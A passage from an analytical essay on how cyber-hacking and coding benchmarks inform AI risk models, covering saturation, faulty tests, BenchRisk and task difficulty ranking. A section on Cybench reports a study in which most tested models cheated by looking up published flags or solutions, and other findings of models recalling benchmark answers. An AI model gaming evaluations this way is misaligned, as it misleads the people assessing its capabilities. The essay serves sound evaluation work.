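The scores in between are 51% for Opus 4.5, 65% for Sonnet 4.6 and 67% for Opus 4.6, with one attempt per task. They come from the *CyberGym* page in the same notes on Anthropic's system card. Epoch AI now uses 74% for Opus 4.6, following a note in the Opus 4.7 system card. The score for Opus 4.6 therefore rose by seven points, presumably because Anthropic changed how it ran the test, although the gap between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had been only two points. Tech Jack Solutions attributes the 67% to a different model, Opus 4.8, which is a good reason to check the system cards before using any of these numbers in a risk model.

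Since April, depthfirst reports, several companies have claimed scores above 90%. The post doesn't name them, so these remain claims.

Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the highest achievable score. It suspects the real maximum is lower. The instructions don't make it very clear that the model has to use the flaw described, and Anthropic reports that its best models crash the program at least 95% of the time if any flaw counts. Many of the remaining attempts scored as failures may therefore be successful attacks on the wrong flaw. depthfirst found the same problem, along with crash reports that didn't match and descriptions that contradicted the repair.

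If the claimed scores above 90% are genuine, the ceiling can't be much lower than that, and Mythos Preview fell short of it by at least seven points. But a company could close some of that gap by learning the benchmark's conventions, without improving its system's hacking ability. depthfirst makes this point about scores between 90% and 95%, and Epoch's explanation suggests it may also apply to scores in the 80s. In June 2026, Epoch called CyberGym essentially saturated, which seems right even though the exact ceiling is unknown.

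The verdict on whether CyberGym is saturated covers only Level 1, the level used for nearly all published scores. The benchmark has four levels, from Level 0, which gives the model the least help, to Level 3, which gives it the most.

### BountyBench and the choice of score

BountyBench was saturated and far from saturated on the day it launched, 21 May 2025. Zhang and colleagues eventually reported results for eight agents, with up to three attempts at each task:

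| Task type | Best score | Tasks solved | Second-best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (repair a described flaw) | 90% | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| Exploit (attack a described flaw) | 67.5% | 27 of 40 | 57.5% |
| Detect (find and attack an undescribed flaw) | 12.5% | 5 of 40 | 5% |

By the six-task rule, BountyBench's patch score had no useful room for improvement at launch, while the exploit score had a moderate amount and the detect score had a great deal. Murray and colleagues first describe the best models as scoring "up to 12.5%" on BountyBench, and they make clear only in their appendix that this is the detect score. A reader who skipped the appendix might think that AI systems were poor at all three kinds of task.

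Very low scores also make it hard to compare agents. The eight agents solved 5, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 of the detect tasks. Even the best agent and one that solved nothing differ on only five tasks, which gives a p-value of 0.0625. The detect score therefore could not clearly separate the best agent from the worst at launch. By choosing it, Murray and colleagues gained a long-lasting indicator, but one that barely distinguished between the agents of 2025.

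Zhang and colleagues anticipated much of this when they built BountyBench. They added two versions between the detect and exploit tasks, one that names the general class of weakness and one that also gives the title of the original bug report. They found that agents often tied when given little information and differed more clearly when given more. As agents improve, testers can move to harder versions that give less information. This should keep BountyBench useful for longer if testers publish which version they ran.

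Published BountyBench scores for newer models are hard to find. Murray and colleagues noted in December 2025 that the leaderboard hadn't been updated, and that their estimates were probably too low as a result. As of July 2026, a Stanford catalogue of task-by-task BountyBench results listed ten agents, all built on models from around the time of the benchmark's launch. Seven average a perfect 1. These averages don't establish that the benchmark is saturated, because the catalogue covers only 28% of the possible agent-task combinations and, for many of its sample tasks, lists only agents that succeeded. Codex CLI with o3, for example, averages 0.96 in the catalogue but scored 12.5% on detect tasks in Zhang and colleagues' paper.

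The 12.5% figure describes the agents of May 2025, and nobody seems to have published results for current systems. CyberGym scores rose from under 20% to 83% in ten months. CyberGym's task is easier because it describes the flaw, but detect scores have probably risen too. Murray and colleagues suggest that they may test current systems in future, which seems to be the only way to find out how much the scores have changed.

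Epoch AI claims that no unsaturated benchmark measures how well AI systems find flaws in source code. BountyBench's detect task measures this ability, and its last published score is very low, but Epoch's list of about fifteen cyber benchmarks doesn't include it. The claim is too strong unless current systems have solved nearly all the detect tasks since that score was published.

Cybench has a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic grouped its Sonnet 4.5 results by how long the fastest human team had taken on each task. According to Murray and colleagues, the model scored about 99% on tasks under 21 minutes, 50% on those from 21 to 90 minutes, and 14% on longer ones. The easy tasks had saturated while the overall score was still 55%. The Cybench leaderboard also lists the hardest task each model has solved, and a model could reach the maximum there with a single success while failing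 half the benchmark.

### How long each one lasted

The next table shows the time from each benchmark's publication to the first model score close to the ceiling. Where it is unclear which model was first, the table gives a range.

| Score | Published | Near the ceiling | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, unaided | August 2024 | November 2025 (89%) or February 2026 (about 100%) | 15 to 18 months |
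| CyberGym, Level 1 | June 2025 | April 2026 (83.1%) or June 2026 (Epoch's verdict) | 10 to 12 months |
| BountyBench, patch | May 2025 | May 2025 (90%) | None |
| BountyBench, exploit | May 2025 | No published score above 67.5% | Unknown |
| BountyBench, detect | May 2025 | No published score above 12.5% | Unknown |

These times fit a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

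For a risk assessor, a benchmark's useful life is shorter because it starts when they adopt it. Cybench was 16 months old when Murray and colleagues published their risk models. If a score of 89% counts as saturated, it had no useful life left for the strongest AI models, and if only 100% counts, it had about two months. CyberGym, which the team screened but didn't use, would have lasted another four to six months. A large, new benchmark was the better choice on this criterion, but the extra months would matter little for a risk model that took a year to build.

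An assessor who wants an indicator to last a year should check how quickly its scores are rising as well as how high they are. The Cybench record suggests being pessimistic about how long an indicator will last, since a straight-line projection made in September 2025 would have been wrong by about half a year.

### What a saturated score can still show

A model that solves every Cybench task can do at least what those tasks require, so its score is a lower bound on its capability, even if other models have reached the same score. Murray and colleagues say a benchmark can saturate because models have become more capable in general or because they have trained on the benchmark itself. In the second case, the score may not be a useful lower bound, because a model that has memorised the answers could score 100% and still be unable to solve a new task of the same difficulty.

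The score has lost its value as an upper limit. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model could carry out some dangerous attack. In Bayesian terms, the score changes the odds as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{not dangerous})}$$

A benchmark can provide almost no evidence about whether a high-scoring model is dangerous and still be very informative about a weaker one. Suppose, hypothetically, that a near-perfect score is 99% likely if a new model is dangerous and 90% likely if it isn't, because almost every leading model now gets one. An assessor who initially put the chance of danger at 50% would raise it to only 52% after seeing such a score. Now suppose a weaker model scores 25%, and that a score this low is 2% likely if the model is dangerous and 40% likely if it isn't. The assessor would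 lower the chance of danger from 50% to about 5%.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a risk other than hacking, a model's ability to act on its own. The Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), reports that the model had saturated most of the company's automated evaluations, which "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy". ASL-4 is one of the higher tiers in Anthropic's safety policy. Once a benchmark is saturated, a developer can no longer point to failed tasks as a reason for thinking a model is safe to release, so it needs a harder test or some other argument.

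Saturated scores can also make two models look equal when they aren't. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI found that many of those benchmarks were close to their ceilings. After adding newer ones with room left, including ExploitGym, it estimated that the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in AI cyber capability and GPT-5.5 about three. Saturation was only part of the explanation, because some of the comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The 90% intervals also overlap, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. Still, the saturated benchmarks alone would not have revealed the difference, which Epoch considers large.

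Cybench (Zhang et al.) remains useful for models some way behind the leaders. Its LLM Stats page gives a score of 39% for xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking, which came out in the same month as Opus 4.5. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of an open-weight coding model, found that the model solved 25% of the 40 tasks when allowed ten attempts at each, while its peers solved between 17% and 27%. The differences within that group could be due to chance, since the Wilson interval for 10 out of 40 runs from 14% to 40%. But the gap between the group and the leading models is real, and it would be larger if every model had been limited to one attempt per task. The report is less convincing when it treats these low scores as evidence of the limits of "frontier" models, because by 2026 frontier models were solving all the tasks they were given.

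A saturated benchmark is therefore a reasonable way to detect when weaker models are catching up. If an open-weight model that now solves a quarter of Cybench has a successor that solves nine tenths, roughly the score of Opus 4.5, assessors can look at what people managed to do with Opus 4.5. They would have good reason to expect the same risks from the new model. Those risks might perhaps be greater, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards. Anthropic continued to report Cybench results for the smaller Sonnet 4.6, which scored 96%, slightly below the maximum.

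## Judging whether a benchmark is validated by its community

A low score means a benchmark has real headroom only if the failed tasks were fair, and an assessor who has not read the tasks needs some reason to think they were. Murray and colleagues rely on community validation, taking proxies such as citation counts and places on influential leaderboards to show that a benchmark is well formulated and accurately measures what it is meant to. In the cyber report, their evidence for Cybench is a further proxy, its wide use, including by Anthropic in its reports on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

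All of these proxies measure popularity. Popularity is useful to a risk assessor, but mostly for a different reason from the one Murray and colleagues give.

### What the proxies can show

A citation shows that someone knows about a benchmark. The citing paper may have run it, listed it among related work or criticised it, and a citation count doesn't distinguish between these. Reuse is somewhat better evidence of validation. For example, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues included Cybench in their own collection of benchmarks, so they presumably got its tasks to run.

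A leaderboard is more informative because it contains results. In July 2025, Princeton University's Cybench leaderboard listed nine AI systems, with the cost of each run and a downloadable log of what the system did. Scores from one leaderboard are easier to compare than scores from different sources, which can differ for the same model. Princeton lists o3-mini at 25%, while Cybench's own leaderboard lists it at 22.5%. Princeton lists Llama 3.1 405B at 0%, while Zhang and colleagues measured 7.5%. The logs are the most useful part for validation, provided outsiders read them to check how a system got its answers.

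Developers' reports often contain the first scores for a new model. But the developer chooses the benchmarks and the software used to run them, and it may report a benchmark simply because its competitors do.

Adoption therefore makes it likely that an assessor will find scores for most new models and be able to compare at least some of them. This is very useful to anyone who wants to update a risk model every few months. But adoption is very weak evidence that the tasks are sound, because many people can run a test without any of them checking it.

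### A popular benchmark with faulty tests

The strongest counterexample is SWE-bench, a programming benchmark published in 2023. In each problem, an AI system must change the code of one of 12 open-source Python projects to fix a reported bug or add a requested feature. Hidden tests then check whether the change works. Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, kept 500, and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

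OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) links the benchmark to risk assessment. At the time, a model's ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of how OpenAI decided whether it posed a "medium" risk from acting on its own. The benchmark would also have passed any check for community validation. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* calls it the long-time gold standard, on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers competed for small leads.

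By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, carried out to learn whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the problems had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

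- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that the problem never mentioned. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three, and models often fixed the one they knew about and failed.
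- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it audited, but that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It audited only problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. This is a sensible way to find faults, since an unfair test makes even a good model fail, but for the same reason faults are far more common in the sample than in the rest of the benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500. If 59.4% of all 500 were close to impossible, it would be hard to explain how models could pass 80.9% of them.

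The 16% is a minimum, because nobody audited the other 362 problems. o3 solved those reliably, so their tests must accept at least one solution, but they might also accept wrong ones. If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best model was already within three points of that.

Some models did pass problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned an unstated requirement, apparently learned from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. Their training data clearly included some of the material, but the exercise doesn't show how many points this added to their scores.

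The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark that made its rivals look good. That is a fair reason to want a second audit, but the published examples are specific enough for anyone to check, and the audit also counts against OpenAI's earlier work.

### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to the new benchmark, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

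This figure is much closer to a rate for the whole benchmark, because an automated filter checked all 731 tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the 286 in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The estimate is still probably a little low, because neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed.

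A broken task can also inflate a model's score if its tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. If all the broken tasks were impossible, no model could score much above 70%, yet the best had reached 80.3%. An assessor therefore can't correct a score just by raising it to allow for broken tasks.

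SWE-bench Verified was popular and had also passed an expert review, so popularity wasn't the only check that failed. Three engineers reviewed each problem and missed faults that became much easier to see once a strong model kept failing the same tasks. Adoption didn't prevent this either, and OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro only five months after making it.

### Cheating on Cybench

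Cybench should be less vulnerable to unfair tests, because a flag is either right or wrong and a system can use any method to get it. But this also means a system can get the flag without hacking anything.

In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested how often this happens. They gave 22 models from seven developers the same 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, with web access and up to 30 minutes per task. They counted it as cheating when a model searched the web for the published solution or flag, or looked for the answer in the test environment instead of breaking into the target. General research on a hacking technique didn't count.

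Each model did the tasks under three sets of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read all 1,518 transcripts for signs of cheating, and a pattern-matching program searched for anything it had missed. Claude rechecked the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled the rest.

| Instruction about cheating | Tasks passed | Passes that involved cheating | Pass rate | Pass rate without cheating |
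|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 of 506 | 78 (37.1%) | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Solve the task legitimately | 204 of 483 | 30 (14.7%) | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Cheating means automatic failure | 185 of 506 | 11 (5.9%) | 36.6% | 34.4% |

The middle row has fewer attempts because the team excluded the run from Grok 4.20, which ended most of its tasks without doing anything.

Without instructions, 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat on at least one task. Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated scores by up to five times. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, but only two without cheating.

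The finding that models cheat is convincing, but "five times" seems too high. A model that looks up an answer might have been able to solve the task anyway. When told to solve the tasks legitimately, GPT-5.4 solved nine cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks without instructions, 8 of them cleanly. When told not to cheat, it solved 20 cleanly. Across the models, the clean pass rate was about 35% under either instruction. The raw score of 41.5% therefore overstated what the models could do by perhaps a fifth on average, which is enough to distort a risk estimate. These comparisons are rough because each model made only one attempt per task in each condition, and the team estimates that two runs of the same model can differ by four tasks by chance.

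The audit has other weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the main judge and one of the models tested, and it had the second-lowest rate of attempted cheating. The pattern-matching and human review should have reduced any bias, but a different judge would have been better. The 37.1% rate also covers only medium-difficulty tasks with web access, so it doesn't apply to Cybench as a whole or to other people's scores.

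Earlier audits found much less cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found it in about 0.3% of Cybench logs, and that Stein, Brown and colleagues found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). The rates differ partly because Dreadnode defines cheating more broadly, counting a search for a known solution even if it finds nothing. Differences in set-up probably also contribute, because other testers may already have told their models not to cheat. NIST also warns that its review may have missed cases.

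An assessor needs to know whether the systems in a particular test had any way to get the answers. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the published reports of all seven developers. Four of them evaluate cyber capabilities, and none reports checking those runs for cheating. An assessor who uses Anthropic's near-perfect Cybench scores should therefore find out whether the models had web access, though the lack of reported checks doesn't prove that the scores were too high. Models given no instructions used web searches in 161 of their 167 attempts at cheating, so cutting off the internet would have prevented nearly all of them.

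### Published solutions

People who enter hacking competitions often publish their solutions afterwards. A model may learn these in training or find them during the test, and both count as contamination because the score reflects access to the answer. Reading transcripts can reveal that a model looked up a solution, but usually not that it remembered one from training, so even the passes Dreadnode classed as clean may be contaminated in some cases.

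Zhang and colleagues chose recent tasks, which at first gave some protection against models having seen them in training. In 2024, nearly all the successful runs were on tasks newer than the model's training data, except for those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it was hard to tell. This protection could only be temporary, and a model trained in 2026 could have seen everything, because the newest tasks are now about two years old, the competition organisers have released detailed solutions, and the benchmark's code and data are public.

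Zhang and colleagues also cite a result from NYU CTF Bench, a set of university-level hacking tasks. Its developers reported that Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after the model's training data ended. The 2023 tasks may have been harder, but that would hardly explain a drop to zero.

Web access made little difference to two 2024 models on Cybench. With a search tool, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one more task than without it, and GPT-4o solved one fewer. *CTFusion* (2026) reports later tests in which web access nearly doubled an AI agent's score on NYU CTF Bench, from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in one run the agent found a public software package with every flag in the benchmark.

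Popularity makes contamination worse, because a widely used benchmark attracts more discussion and more copies of its tasks, and developers have more reason to do well on it. CrowdStrike's post *Benchmaxxing* (2026) adds that developers can overfit to a public test without training on it, by checking the score after each change and keeping the changes that raise it. CrowdStrike sells security products and is promoting its own private tests, but the argument is sound. Wide use, which Murray and colleagues count in a benchmark's favour, can therefore also make its scores less reliable.

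### Checking the tasks directly

An assessor can rely less on a benchmark's popularity by checking the benchmark directly. The most basic check is to have someone solve every task. Cybench provides good evidence that its tasks are possible. Each task comes with a solution script, which the developers run automatically to confirm that the task still works, and a human team had already solved each one in competition.

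A working solution isn't always enough to show that a problem is fair. Every SWE-bench problem also had one, the code change that the project's programmers made. Many of the problems were still unfair because those programmers knew things that the problem description left out. The solver should be independent and see only what the AI system sees.

Reviewing transcripts finds different faults. It makes sense to read some successful runs, which can reveal cheating, and some repeated failures, which can reveal broken tasks. This is a lot of work, as Dreadnode's runs averaged about 111 messages each. Its AI judge tended to miss cheating in the longest ones, so the team added the other stages.

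Held-out tasks, which nobody has published, are the best protection against contamination. If a system does much worse on new private tasks than on public ones of similar difficulty, the public score is probably too high. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks for faults, so they have to trust whoever wrote them or rely on an independent auditor.

### BenchRisk

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer a more systematic check, BenchRisk, in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. They take a definition of a benchmark that includes adoption by a community of researchers, and replace that part with use by decision-makers. They then look for "failure modes", ways a benchmark could mislead those decision-makers. From the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks, they collected 57 failure modes and 196 precautions against them.

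Each failure mode gets a severity between 0 and 1, based on expert judgement. Its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case, and each precaution that the benchmark's developers have taken reduces the severity, the likelihood or both. The benchmark earns points for the risk it removes:

$$\text{points}=\sum_f s_f\left[1-\prod_m (1-a_m)(1-b_m)\right]$$

Here $s_f$ is the severity of failure mode $f$, and $a_m$ and $b_m$ are the fractions by which precaution $m$ reduces its severity and likelihood. For example, a developer who can run a benchmark an unlimited number of times can tune a system to it, a failure mode with a severity of 0.8. Restricting access reduces the likelihood by 70%, which leaves a risk of 0.24 and earns the benchmark 0.56 points. A benchmark that anyone can download and run, such as Cybench, would earn no points for this precaution.

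McGregor and colleagues add up the points in each of five categories and rescale each total to a range of 0 to 100. "Longevity" covers whether scores stay meaningful over time, "correctness" covers bias, "comprehensiveness" covers whether the tasks represent what the benchmark claims to test, "consistency" covers random variation, and "intelligibility" covers whether users will understand the results. The table shows five of the 26 benchmarks.

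| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (safety of AI responses) | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI, private version (abstract puzzles) | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI, public version | 9 | 69 | 44 | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
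| MMLU (general knowledge) | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |

Longevity is by far the weakest category, with 20 of the 26 benchmarks scoring 11 or less. Making the tasks public lowers the score. The two versions of ARC-AGI score much the same in every other category, but keeping the tasks secret raises longevity from 9 to 52. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to academic incentives, because researchers are expected to publish their data so that others can reproduce the results. Publication also helps a benchmark spread, so the usual way of gaining community validation tends to shorten a benchmark's useful life.

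BenchRisk would be most useful to an assessor as a checklist. Its scores measure the precautions that developers say they have taken, and can be produced without examining a benchmark's tasks. SWE-bench Verified isn't among the 26 benchmarks it scored, but three engineers reviewed each of its problems, which would presumably have earned it credit for correctness. The scores also involve a fair amount of judgement. When five of the researchers separately scored the same benchmark, they agreed unanimously on 117 of the 196 precautions. At least one of them had also helped to create AILuminate, the top-ranked benchmark. None of the 26 tests hacking, so an assessor would have to score Cybench or BountyBench from scratch.

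### Adoption takes time

A benchmark needs months to collect citations and appear in developers' reports, and AI systems improve in the meantime. If an assessor had waited a year for signs of adoption, Cybench would have had only three to six months left before a score came near its ceiling, and CyberGym would have had none. Requiring community validation therefore favours benchmarks that are about to fail the headroom requirement. Popularity can also bring scores to the ceiling sooner by giving developers a reason to improve them.

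Murray and colleagues seem to have had this problem with BountyBench. In making their case for it, they describe its tasks and difficulty but don't mention any use by other researchers or developers. The benchmark was only seven months old, so there can't have been much. They still say it meets the criterion, and they were probably right to include it, but they can't have based that decision on the kind of adoption they describe for Cybench.

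An assessor can audit a new benchmark as soon as it comes out, without waiting for its community to validate it. OpenAI argues that this has become easier now that AI agents can inspect tasks, run the tests and investigate failures. Having five engineers review every task in a 40-task benchmark would take 200 reviews, compared with 1,430 for the flagged part of SWE-bench Pro. For a very large benchmark, the assessor could review a random sample. If 5% of the tasks were broken, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. Kouremetis and colleagues cite Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), who used a checklist to reduce the overestimation of performance by 33% on CVE-Bench, which was published the same year.

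An early audit will miss some faults. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by looking at tasks that a strong model kept failing, but this doesn't work when models fail nearly everything, as they did on BountyBench's detect tasks. Auditors would have to repeat the audit as systems improve, especially when a few persistent failures account for most of the remaining headroom.

An audit also doesn't supply scores for other models, which is the real advantage of a popular benchmark. But assessors can often produce those scores themselves. On Princeton's leaderboard, a run of all 40 Cybench tasks cost between $0.48 and $266, depending on the model. Current systems work for longer and cost more. Dreadnode's runs averaged 3.7 million tokens (fragments of text) per task. The cost is still likely to be small compared with that of the weeks or months of expert time that go into a risk model,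 so it seems better to require an audit and treat popularity as a convenience.

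## Ranking a benchmark's tasks by difficulty

Even when a benchmark's tasks are sound, its result is hard to interpret because it is a list of the tasks a system solved and failed. With 40 tasks there are about a trillion possible lists, and no expert could say what each one implies for a ransomware gang. Murray and colleagues therefore want tasks ranked by difficulty, so that the hardest task a system can solve represents the whole list.

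Ranking tasks by difficulty greatly reduces the number of estimates experts must make. In the small-firm ransomware scenario, each expert judged ten risk factors at five capability levels, one for each sample task. That came to 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a written reason. Considering every combination of the five tasks would have required 32 cases per factor, or 320 estimates per expert. Using a percentage score would also have kept the number down, but it is harder to picture what a system can do from "solves 60% of Cybench" than from a named task it can solve.

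Murray and colleagues state in the methodology paper that the method assumes a system that can solve a hard task can also solve all the easier ones. Social scientists call a set of items with this property a Guttman scale, after the sociologist Louis Guttman. For example, questions about height form a perfect Guttman scale, because anyone taller than 180 cm is also taller than 170 cm. If a benchmark were a perfect Guttman scale, you could tell which tasks a system had solved from how many it had solved.

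Suppose five tasks are ranked from easiest to hardest, and a system solves only tasks 1, 2 and 4. An assessor who counts successes would put it at level 3, one who looks for the hardest success would put it at level 4, and a cautious one who stops at the first failure might put it at level 2. On a perfect scale, any system that solves a task also solves every easier one, and all three assessors would agree. The gap between their answers therefore roughly indicates how badly that assumption fails.

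### First solve time

Cybench's tasks already have an order because each comes with a first solve time. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks so that these times, from two minutes to almost 25 hours, rise by a roughly constant percentage from one task to the next. They had to reconstruct many of the times from contest records, and the method varied between competitions.

| Competition | Tasks | Teams | Source of the time |
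|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox | 17 | 4,493 | Earliest solve among the eight teams that solved everything, measured from the start of the contest |
| SekaiCTF | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcement of the first solve, measured from the task's release |
| Glacier | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcement of the first solve, measured from the start of the contest |
| HKCert | 2 | Over 500 | Estimate from the organisers' messages |

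In HackTheBox and Glacier, the clock started for every task at once, so a recorded time of five hours may reflect five hours of work, or one hour of work by a team that started the task four hours in. The fastest of 4,493 teams will also tend to be quicker than the fastest of 831 on an equally hard task, so times from different contests aren't quite comparable.

The HKCert login task, described earlier, has the most uncertain time. The organisers announced its first solvers 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest, but they had released a second wave of tasks at the four-hour mark without saying which tasks were in it. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the login task was one of them, partly because the organisers had labelled it easy, and gave it a time of 52 minutes. This sensible guess ranks the task 22nd of the 42 that Murray and colleagues use. If the task had been available from the start,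 it would rank about 36th.

Murray and colleagues point out two more general faults with using solve time to measure difficulty. Some tasks take a long time because they are tedious, not because they are technically hard, and the time recorded is the fastest team's rather than a typical team's. The need for specialised knowledge is probably a third fault, since a task may depend on one detail of an obscure file format that people need hours to find but a language model may have learned in training. The share of teams that solved each task would be a useful second measure, since it depends less on one exceptional team.

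These faults matter more for exact ranks than for the broad order. When Cybench's tasks are sorted by the fastest team's time, each took about 18% longer than the one before, on average. If luck could easily halve or double a time, it could move a task about four places up or down. The tasks ranked 17th, 19th and 20th have times of 42, 43 and 45 minutes, so their order is almost no evidence of which is harder. A difference between five minutes and five hours is much stronger evidence.

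The broad order did predict what AI systems could do in 2024. Without help, no model that Zhang and colleagues tested solved a task with a time above 11 minutes, while at least one solved 73% of the tasks with times up to 11 minutes. In their 2025 pilot, Murray and colleagues cite a test of five models by the US and UK government AI institutes. Every model reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks with times of up to 32 minutes, and successes on slower tasks were rare. Murray and colleagues conclude that models rarely solve a slow task without also solving faster ones.

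That conclusion is right about very slow tasks, but the 2024 results fit it much less well for quick ones. Zhang and colleagues write that most attempts at tasks of up to 11 minutes succeeded, which their scores don't support. The 73% appears to be 8 tasks out of 11. Eight models would have made 88 attempts at those tasks, and the published scores add up to only 31 successes, or 35%.

### Ranking tasks with an AI model

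BountyBench has no equivalent of first solve time. It does list the payment for each flaw, but Murray and colleagues found that this and similar figures didn't always match how hard the tasks were. This isn't surprising, because an organisation may pay more for a flaw that could do more damage, even if it was easy to find. The team used an AI model to rank the tasks in four ways:

- The model gives each task a difficulty score.
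- It estimates how long a person would need to solve each task.
- It picks the easiest task in the full set, removes it, and repeats this until none are left.
- It does the same with the hardest task, which produces a list from the other end.

The methodology paper, published in the same month, describes only three lists and leaves out the estimate of human solving time. It also says that the scores use a fixed scale, such as 0 to 100, with examples of easy and hard tasks as reference points. The fourth list may not change the result much, but reproducing the BountyBench ranking requires all four.

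The team merges the lists with a Borda count, a voting method that adds up each task's positions. Suppose the lists rank four tasks from easiest to hardest as ABCD, BACD, ABDC and ACBD.

| Task | ABCD | BACD | ABDC | ACBD | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 15 |

The task with the lowest sum is ranked easiest, so the merged order is ABCD. Three of the four lists differ from this order, each by only one swap of adjacent tasks.

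Kendall's W measures how well the lists agree, from 0 (the position sums are all equal) to 1 (the lists are identical):

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of lists, $n$ is the number of tasks, and $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each task's position sum and the average sum. The average sum in this example is 10, so $S$ = 25 + 4 + 4 + 25 = 58. With four lists and four tasks, W is 696/960, or 0.725. Four random lists would give a W of 0.25 on average, so 0.725 indicates fairly strong agreement.

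Agreement between the lists doesn't make them accurate, though. If the AI model underestimates how hard one type of flaw is to find, it will probably rank that type too low in all four lists. The Borda count won't correct this, because it only removes errors that differ from list to list.

To compare the ranking with human judgement, Murray and colleagues had one cybersecurity expert rank a subset of the tasks for the cyber report and checked how well the two orders matched. The methodology paper describes a similar check and gives Kendall's W as an example of a suitable measure. Murray and colleagues report a "high correlation" and conclude that the ranking is accurate.

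How reassuring this agreement is depends on the value of W. When W compares only two rankings, such as one from an expert and one from an AI model, random rankings give an average W of 0.5, and a W of 0.75 corresponds to an ordinary rank correlation of only 0.5. The expert and the AI model could also make the same mistake, because both judge how hard a task looks on paper. Neither ranking shows which tasks will be hard for an AI agent in practice.

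Two tasks in the published ranking have the same title but are 14 places apart, at 31st and 45th. The title describes a flaw in the machine-learning tool MLflow that lets an attacker write files and then run code. The tasks may involve different flaws with very different details, but an assessor would want to know the reason for the gap.

### Do AI systems follow the order?

The cyber report contains a good test of the BountyBench ranking, although Murray and colleagues include it for another purpose. The best agent they knew of, Codex CLI with o3, had solved five of the detect tasks. A perfect ranking would have put those tasks in the first five places, but the team's ranking put them 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st of 47.

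The agent is at level 5 if the level is its number of successes, and at level 41 if the level is the rank of its hardest success. The team placed it at level 14, using a compromise rule explained in the next section. Experts then had to imagine a system that could solve the 14 easiest tasks, but the real agent had solved only two of them. It missed the Lunary flaw described earlier, which is the 6th easiest task.

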